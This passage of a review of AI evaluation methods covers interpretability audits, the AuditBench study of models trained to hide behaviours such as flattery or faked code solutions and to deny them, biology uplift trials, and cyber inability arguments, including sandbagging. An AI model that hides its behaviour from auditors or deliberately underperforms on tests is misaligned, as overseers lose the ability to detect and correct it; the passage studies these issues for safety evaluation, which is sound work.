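But simple methods can sometimes discover things too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find that many sentences in CoLA, a dataset for judging grammar, had the wrong label. In another dataset, they found that AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and human ones in a space. They later found that ordinary classifiers exposed both problems. The classifiers needed the datasets' labels but no description of the flaws. The researchers only had to look at where a classifier disagreed with the labels, or at which tokens it responded to most strongly.

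In both cases, the researchers still found the flaws with the autoencoder first, and we can't know whether they would have found them without it. On CoLA's mislabelled sentences, a single latent gave the correct answer considerably more often than the ordinary classifier. An autoencoder also has many separate features to inspect, whereas a classifier combines everything into one score.

A more serious problem for safety work is that autoencoders may miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Common concepts may be enough to explain why headlines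 succeed, but an auditor may be looking for a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual situations.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared simple and complex tools when the investigator did not know the target. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model further, in one of two ways, not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

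The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the simple condition, it could only chat with the model and set its instructions. In the others, it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Uses activations? | Success rate |
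|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatic prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many automatic prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with many automatic prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they helped greatly with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. In one version of that model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, because features related to regulation had led it to ask about AI policy. This is the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues have in mind. However, two of the tools with automatic prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

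In another case, a model faked its solutions, and the autoencoder's features gave a good clue by pointing to the format of competitive-programming problems. The agent asked general coding questions instead and failed to find the behaviour. An autoencoder can propose a concept nobody has named, but that is only useful if the investigator knows what to do with it.

The best tools also had a larger total budget, because a second language model wrote their prompts and tool output did not count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. Some of their gain may come from trying more prompts, as with the simple retrying agents on HumanEval. A fairer baseline would give the chat-only agent the same total budget.

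The gains were also concentrated in models that had learned from documents, where having the model continue raw text succeeded in up to 87 percent of runs. A model trained on documents that describe its own behaviour may simply reproduce them. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. On these, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models best resemble those that auditors will face.

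None of the 13 conditions measures how often the agent would succeed without questioning the model. Flattery and agreeing with users' mistakes are well-known problems in chatbots, so an agent that always gave the same ten common suspicions would probably identify some of the behaviours. Running that agent would show how much of the 35.5 percent came from the conversations.

Access to activations has helped more in some other audits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who built an agent that compared a model's activations before and after additional training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only use prompts. This method requires a copy of the model from before the training, which the developer will usually have but an outside auditor may not.

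## A biology trial with an internet-only control group

A model's test scores only partly show whether it could help an amateur do dangerous biology, because the danger depends on what a person can achieve with its help. *Uplift* is how much access to a model improves what people can do. Evaluators measure it by comparing people who have the model with a reference condition, a group that does the same task without it.

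The simplest measure subtracts one group's success rate from the other's. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio:

U = (result with the model) / (result without it)

If a model raises a success rate from 1 to 3 percent, the difference is 2 points and U is 3, while a rise from 60 to 80 percent gives a difference of 20 points and a U of 1.33. A ratio suits dangers where even rare successes matter, but it is unstable when few people succeed without the model and infinite when nobody does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, though in a small study it may be due to chance. If 3 percent of people can do a task unaided, a control group of 20 has a 54 percent chance of containing none of them.

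### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They report that earlier laboratory studies were rare and either short or limited to about ten people. This trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, who worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core series, and the main measure of success was completing all three.

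Participants had equipment and materials but no teacher or written procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to the internet-only group, which could use search engines, textbooks and videos. They blocked this group's access to language models, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other 77 participants had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

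The researchers tried to make access to the models the only difference between the groups. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the team had registered its main measure in advance. Four people in the internet-only group admitted occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

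Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6 percent). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and U is 0.79. This difference is too small to show that the models hindered people, since one more success in the language-model group would have made the counts equal.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance overall. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7 against 62.5 percent), but the researchers made many such comparisons, and some will look significant by chance.

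So few people finished the core sequence that Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true multiple is in that range. For the core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because the model also uses results from tasks where the group with language models did better. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

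### What 5.2 percent means without a control group

Without the internet-only group, people would have had to guess how many novices could succeed with only the internet, and their guesses varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. The last column divides the actual 5.2 percent by each possible internet-only figure.

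| Where the internet-only figure comes from | Internet-only success rate | U |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that novices cannot do it | 0% | infinite |
| The control group | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 0.65 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 0.43 |
| Virologists | 30% | 0.17 |

Without the control group, readers could have drawn either of two wrong conclusions from the trial. Those who believed the work was impossible for novices would have concluded that language models had made four amateurs potentially dangerous, while those who trusted the virologists would have concluded that the models were a serious hindrance.

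The control group also matters for interpreting the cell-growing result. Among novices with AI, 68.8 percent learned the skill, but so did more than half of the internet-only group. Without that comparison, the 68.8 percent would be alarming, since people usually learn this skill from an experienced colleague. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

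The forecasters had expected 27 percent of the group with models to succeed, more than twice their forecast for the control group. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, describes the novice baseline as one of the trial's main benefits, because experts had disagreed about it and future trials can now build on it.

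### The same models on written questions

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. AI companies had used scores below expert level to help rule out serious risk, and could no longer do so once the models outscored the experts.

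That comparison involves no novices. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did test novices, on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. The models they could use included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory trial also offered. This makes it possible to compare uplift on paper with uplift in the laboratory:

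| Task | Internet only | With language models | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (questions) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (questions) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long-Form Virology (design exercise) | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Core sequence (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16×" more accurate overall, but this figure is a ratio of odds. In their adjusted results, accuracy rose from about 5 to just over 17 percent, so U is about 3.4.

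The question scores come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Some participants had experience in testing language models, so they may have been better than most novices at getting useful answers. The control scores are also very low. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a participant has to identify every true one. Random guessing would succeed about 6 percent of the time with four statements and 0.1 percent with ten, so the control score of 5.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test may be little better than guessing. A very low control score in the denominator can make U large even when most answers with the model are still wrong, as they were here.

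The design exercise is the only one of the eight where people with models did no better than the control group. The researchers had given all participants the published paper that the exercise was based on, and suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so the evidence is imperfect. Still, it suggests that uplift depends on what the control group has, and that a model will look more useful if the control group must search for the key document than if it already has it.

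Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test and laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five participants with model access never uploaded an image, although a photograph would be an obvious way to ask what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, on written tasks, models alone often outscored novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, the best model scored 60.5 percent alone, while novices with models scored 42.2 percent.

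Yet neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. This suggests that using the models more would not have been enough, though using them more skilfully might still have helped.

### Which effects the trial rules out

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the group with models would complete the core sequence. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 percent. With five successes in the control group, about 13 of the 77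 people with models would have had to succeed for the result to be significant.

The models may have made a difference even though the trial found no significant one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide in advance how much uplift would be dangerous (U ≥ 5, for example) and then test whether the true effect is smaller. The trial is informative for that threshold, since the 95 percent interval for the observed ratio on the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (Its upper end matches that of the pooled estimate by coincidence.) If a doubling would already be dangerous, the trial is inconclusive, because the interval includes 2.

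The forecasters expected that if a future trial found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without, the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak would roughly double, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The results of this trial make an effect of that size very unlikely for the models and people it tested. The forecasts are opinions about a risk that nobody can measure directly, but they help to show how large a laboratory effect would matter for outbreak risk.

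The result depends on the participants as well as the models. Half the participants studied biological subjects. None could work on the tasks outside the sessions, and the trial supplied the laboratory and materials. A malicious person might be more determined and have more time, but would also have to find a laboratory, so the trial could overestimate or underestimate how much the models would help such a person. It also provides little evidence about experts, who ask better questions and can spot a wrong answer.

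### Models that no longer represent the state of the art

By METR's count, four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants received some of them only in the last weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between training a model and releasing it. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using cheaper benchmarks in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a formula fitted to the results of earlier trials, but there are too few comparable trials so far. Their survey of published studies contains three values of U for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 1.3 to 2.1, on different written tasks and with different participants.

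New evidence suggests that the models' mistakes explain part of the 2025 result. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a policy research organisation, reviewed participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one core task that begins with a design decision on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as getting this decision right, because the materials they requested included the correct ones. The notebooks show that only 29 of them used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

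The success rate at the hands-on stage was 21 percent if all 56 had a workable plan, but 41 percent if only 29 did, so lack of manual skill was less of an obstacle than it had appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions, and they expect future trials to show more uplift.

This prediction is plausible but untested. Some people who started from a wrong plan might have failed at the lab work even with a correct one, and better advice would raise uplift only if the internet-only group did not find the same answers by searching. In the original trial, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. The forecasters, who knew the 2025 results but had not seen this reanalysis, expected only modest progress, with a median prediction of 7 percent for a group with 2026 models.

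Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, though newer benchmarks are becoming more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, because figures chosen for papers may be less ambiguous than what researchers see every day. These tasks test the agent's own performance, so finding out whether it makes novices more successful would still require a control group of novices working without it.

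### People as a yardstick

Many benchmarks report only an ordinary human baseline, in which nobody works with the model. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 such baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They conclude that the methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure how people and models differ, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. They offer a checklist for running and reporting baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, similarly calls for reporting how many people took part, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

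Small samples can produce misleading claims. Suppose that specialists would average 65 percent on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that a model scores 60. If the evaluators recruit five specialists, there is about a 23 percent chance that the five will average less than 60 and the model will appear to beat specialists. With 50 specialists, the chance is below 1 percent. A larger sample doesn't help if it is drawn from the wrong group. Testing 50 students who average 45 percent would give a precise estimate of how students perform, but it wouldn't show whether the model beats specialists.

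Time, tools and incentives can change the result just as much. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up but not ask colleagues. Working virologists can usually take longer and ask someone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the individual experts' average of 22 percent but about the same as teams of top virologists. Most of the novices who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard question.

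Comparisons with people also depend on which model score evaluators use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 10.7 percent alone, and the best scored 21.1 percent. Comparing the best model with the average person favours the model, because evaluators have selected the top scorer among the models but not among the people.

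On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, another of the eight task sets, how well novices with language models appear to do depends on the comparison group. They scored 25.3 percent, which was better than novices with internet only, so the models gave them uplift. But experts with internet access and no language models scored 32.5 percent, so the novices had not reached expert level. The comparison with other novices bears on how many more people might attempt something dangerous, and the comparison with experts bears on whether those people would be as capable as people who already could.

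The best model working alone scored 49.2 percent, which was higher than the experts' score. Experts who could use the model might have matched it by copying all its answers, or beaten it by correcting a few. The study didn't test experts with language models, though, and they wouldn't necessarily have done as well as the model alone. The novices had leading models and scored about half as much as the best one did by itself.

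The laboratory trial included no experts. Trained biologists working under the same rules would have shown how much of the core sequence a competent person can finish in eight weeks. If most had succeeded, both novice groups' low scores would have reflected a lack of skill that the models did not make up for. If most had failed, the tasks would have been too hard, or the time limit too short, for the trial to show much about the models.

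## Cyber inability arguments: using easy tasks to rule out hard ones

Developers can't run a trial like the one in biology for every new model, so they usually look for a quicker way to argue that a model is safe. The simplest is an *inability argument*. If a dangerous task depends on an easier one, and the model fails the easier one, it can't do the dangerous one either. For example, a model that can't find a security flaw in a small practice program presumably can't find one in the software that runs a power grid.

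The easy task is a companion task, which evaluators in this field call a *proxy task*. An inability argument doesn't depend on safeguards. If it is sound, the model can't do the dangerous task even for someone who gets past its refusals.

### From a cyber risk to a test

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) makes such an argument about cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Companies already write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. The template starts from a broad claim about risk and replaces it with narrower claims until it reaches one that evaluators can test directly.

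| Stage | Claim in the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | A list of the ways it could cause harm |
| Risk model | It can't raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at attacking critical infrastructure | Expert agreement that this is among the easiest routes to serious harm |
| Proxy task | It can't bring a non-expert up to an apprentice's score on practice exercises | Proof that the exercises predict real ability, and data on how apprentices score |
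| Test | It stayed below that score in a particular set-up | Proof that evaluators got the best out of the model |

Each risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to cover at least the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. In their template, a non-expert might be a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and an apprentice has one to three years of experience. "Uplift" there means moving up one of these levels, so it isn't the ratio U.

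The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can grade them. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To choose the pass mark, evaluators need a reference condition that shows how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues warn that volunteers in an experiment may be less motivated than real attackers.

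A low score is also weak evidence of inability unless the evaluators tried hard to raise it. For the most capable attackers, evaluators following the template should give the model tools, improve its prompts and train it further on worked examples until more effort brings little improvement. They should also consider *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

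They list other ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick exercises the model does badly on. Scores on separate exercises may not show what the model can do when it combines skills. A hostile state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws and get more out of it than the evaluators did. Developers can partly compensate by setting the pass mark low, so that a model can be somewhat better than its score suggests without being dangerous.

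The template treats every claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities instead. If an argument needs five independent claims and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent. A model can be harmless even if one of the claims is false, so the other 41 percent isn't the chance that the model is dangerous.

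### Is the easy task necessary?

The argument tacitly assumes that no model can do the dangerous task without being able to do the easy one. Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks in two different ways. In one place, they require only that performance on the proxy correlate with the dangerous capability. In another, they call a proxy adequate if failing it implies that the risk is of no concern. The argument needs the second, stronger condition, because even if models that do well on practice exercises are usually better at real attacks, an unusual model could fail the exercises and still carry out an attack.

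Barnett and Thiergart (2024) object to proxy tasks in *Declare and Justify* because if a system can complete the dangerous task by a route the evaluators didn't anticipate, its failure on the proxy is weak evidence that it is safe. For instance, a model that can't find flaws in code might still get into a network by guessing an employee's password. The template would cover this example by listing password attacks as a separate risk model, but the developer would then have to show that the list of risk models is complete.

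Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to justify the premise for human misuse if they understand possible attacks as well as attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, because it may exploit weaknesses in ways that no person would.

The advice to start with the easiest risk models has a similar weakness. A model might be of little use to a novice but very useful to an expert who can spot its mistakes. The biology trial also left this possibility open. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also let attackers carry out many more attacks without becoming more skilled, which a scale of skill levels wouldn't capture.

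A single model that fails the easy task and completes the hard one would refute the premise, so evaluators can look for such cases among existing models. Finding none supports the premise only modestly, because the next model may have a different mix of abilities. Some orderings are more plausible than others. For example, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they know of no rigorous way to establish this in advance.

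Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with review by outside experts. Development of high-risk systems would stop if the justification was inadequate. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, their rule would probably stop such development immediately. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the requirement to stop, because critics could then look for ways a model might do the hard task without being able to do the easy one.

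### What a clear result is worth

If the premise is only usually true, passing a model as safe still reduces the estimated risk, but by an amount that depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. Let d be the probability that a model is dangerous before the test, s the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and c the share of safe models that it clears. The risk that remains after a clear result is

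d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)c]

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and clears 90 percent of the safe ones. It clears 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 20/830, or 2.4 percent. If the test flags only 40 percent of the dangerous models, it clears 60 of them, and the chance rises to 60/870, or 6.9 percent. The table also shows the case where half the models are dangerous. All the rows assume that the test clears 90 percent of safe models.

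| Risk before the test | Dangerous models flagged | Risk after a clear result | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 53% |
| 10% | 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 18% | 89% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The strict form of the inability argument assumes the inputs in the first row. These inputs are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well, because there is no large collection of models known to be dangerous.

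A second test helps only if it catches models that the first one missed. Two independent tests that each flag 80 percent of dangerous models would together miss 4 percent, which lowers the remaining risk from 2.4 to about 0.5 percent. But the tests could realistically miss the same models if one team writes them all and runs them with the same harness.

A capable model can fail a test because of a poor harness. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes results on CyberSecEval 2 tests that involve exploiting a common type of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5 percent of them with the original harness. With a new harness from Google's Project Naptime, the same model succeeded on 71 percent with one attempt and 100 percent with several. If the threshold for concern had been anywhere between 5 and 71 percent, the model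 would have scored below it with the old harness and above it with the new one.

The share of dangerous models that a test flags also depends on how dangerous they are. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model danger as a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If a model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, their equations imply that the chance of missing the crossing is

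exp(−∫ r(u) du), from y* to y

where r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u. Suppose that r is 0.5 at every level. The tests then catch 39 percent of models that are one unit past the threshold and 80 percent of those that are 3.2 units past it. The same tests can therefore be the weak screen or the strong one in the table above. They are least reliable for a model that has only just crossed, which is when a developer most needs the warning. Bova and colleagues recommend spending on tests near the current frontier and also on tests for more severe dangers, so that a crossing doesn't go unnoticed for long.

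### OpenAI's cheap tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses automated tests to help decide whether to run more intensive ones. Every model it covers goes through these *scalable evaluations*, which measure proxies for a dangerous capability. Each evaluation has an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If the scores are below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can request a *deep dive*, such as attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

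A clear result on the automated tests can therefore end the inquiry, although the group also weighs other evidence and may ask for more. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that automated tests can keep up with more frequent releases. In the invented example with the stronger screen, 170 of the 1,000 models would go on to a deep dive. That avoids 830 deep dives, but 20 of the models that skip one are dangerous.

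The framework calls for tests with high recall and precision. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. The stronger screen has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 47 percent. The framework's main text sets no minimum for either, so readers can't work out how much risk is supposed to remain when a test doesn't flag a model.

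OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating its models by testing them at their highest settings, with the best available harness and in a version that rarely refuses. Even so, its framework treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in the real world, whereas an inability argument needs an upper bound. Under the framework, OpenAI uses judgement to account for this uncertainty and reassesses when elicitation methods improve.

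This is version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, and it seems to be the latest OpenAI has published. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the framework's "High" and "Critical" levels in November. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, addresses models covered by the EU's AI Act.

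In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI launched its first models under version 2, o3 and o4-mini, after determining that neither reached High in any category.

OpenAI can no longer make that claim for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. After further tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical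 in November, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

The announcement of 7 August shows how an inability argument should work when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI tightened its controls because it could no longer show that Astra wasn't dangerous, even though it hadn't shown that it was. Once a model has the capability, a developer needs another kind of safety case. Goemans and colleagues mention two, based either on controls that stop the model from causing harm or on evidence that it behaves well even when it could cause harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly focuses on alignment, closed-off environments, blocking and monitoring.

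### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Most capture-the-flag exercises test one skill or a short sequence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a *cyber range*, a simulated company network in which an agent must complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking control of it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports how far each model got.

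With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Separate exercises couldn't have produced these results, because an exercise on a single skill starts the agent in the right place with the information it needs. On the range, the agent has to find the information itself, recognise what it is useful for and still have it available many steps later. The range results also show how much a larger token budget helps, which matters because an attacker can buy more tokens without any technical skill.

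The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it doesn't show that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company. But the results show how quickly an inability claim can become outdated, since another model finished the range about two months after Opus 4.6 failed to.

### Why success on long tasks can jump

Suppose that a task has L steps, that each succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ruins the attempt. The chance of completing the task is then

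p^L

| Success per step (p) | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 73% |

Raising the per-step success rate from 0.50 to 0.80 is a large improvement on single steps but hardly changes the results on the 32-step task, whereas raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 looks small on single steps but makes success on the 32-step task common instead of rare.

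The AISI results roughly fit this pattern. If every step were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, an average of 9.8 steps would imply a per-step success rate p of about 0.91 and a 5 percent chance of finishing. Finishing 3 times in 10 would imply a p of about 0.96. The average number of steps completed is therefore a better warning sign than the number of completed attacks, which was zero until Mythos Preview.

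The formula explains why Barnett and Thiergart worry about *precursor capabilities*, easier abilities that developers expect to see before dangerous ones. Developers who rely on them assume they will have enough time between the two to stop and add safeguards. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.99 between one evaluation and the next, the dangerous ability may go from moderate in one model to reliable in its successor. Barnett and Thiergart add that a precursor and the dangerous ability could appear together if both depend on some third factor.

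### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when performance rose sharply.

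Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so the score behaves like p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer. When they rescored each of GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of edits needed to correct it, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit. By choosing a harsh enough metric, they made abilities seem to emerge in image models too.

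Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and that a model's average error in predicting the correct answers often fell before its score rose. They doubted that scoring explained everything, since some of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

For safety, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Harm usually depends on completing the task, and an attacker who stops one step short of a database gets no data from it. A metric that gives no credit for partial success is therefore the right measure of danger, and by that measure the jump is real. Schaeffer and colleagues' result means that evaluators may be able to predict the jump if they also measure something that improves gradually, such as success per step.

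Measuring the single-step success rate, p, precisely enough is harder. If a model succeeds on 95 of 100 single steps, sampling error alone gives p a range of about 0.89 to 0.98. The predicted success rate on a ten-step task then ranges from 31 to 82 percent. Easy tasks are least informative when p is high, because small changes in p then have the largest effect on the predicted result for the hard task.

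### When steps are not independent

The formula also assumes that steps are independent. In real tasks they are not, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. It can be higher if the agent notices its mistakes and tries again. If p is 0.90 and the agent gets one independent retry at each step, its chance of completing each step rises to 0.99, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35 to 90 percent.

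The formula can overestimate a model's chance of completing a task when success rates differ between steps. If a model always succeeds on nine steps and always fails on the tenth, its average p is 0.90, but it never completes the task. An inability argument is strongest in this case, provided that the failed step has no substitute. Evaluators would have to report each step separately, because the average hides the failed step.

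Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, along with the plan and all the information they needed. The steps didn't get harder, but accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when the record of their work already contained some. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this effect.

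On a broader range of tasks, treating steps as independent is a fair first approximation. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) showed that METR's data roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human work. If that is right, the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's 2025 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about 15 minutes and an hour, so the ratio was closer to a quarter.

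### Predicting hard tasks from text prediction

The cheapest companion task of all is predicting the next word. A model's *perplexity* on a text is

exp(−average log probability of each token)

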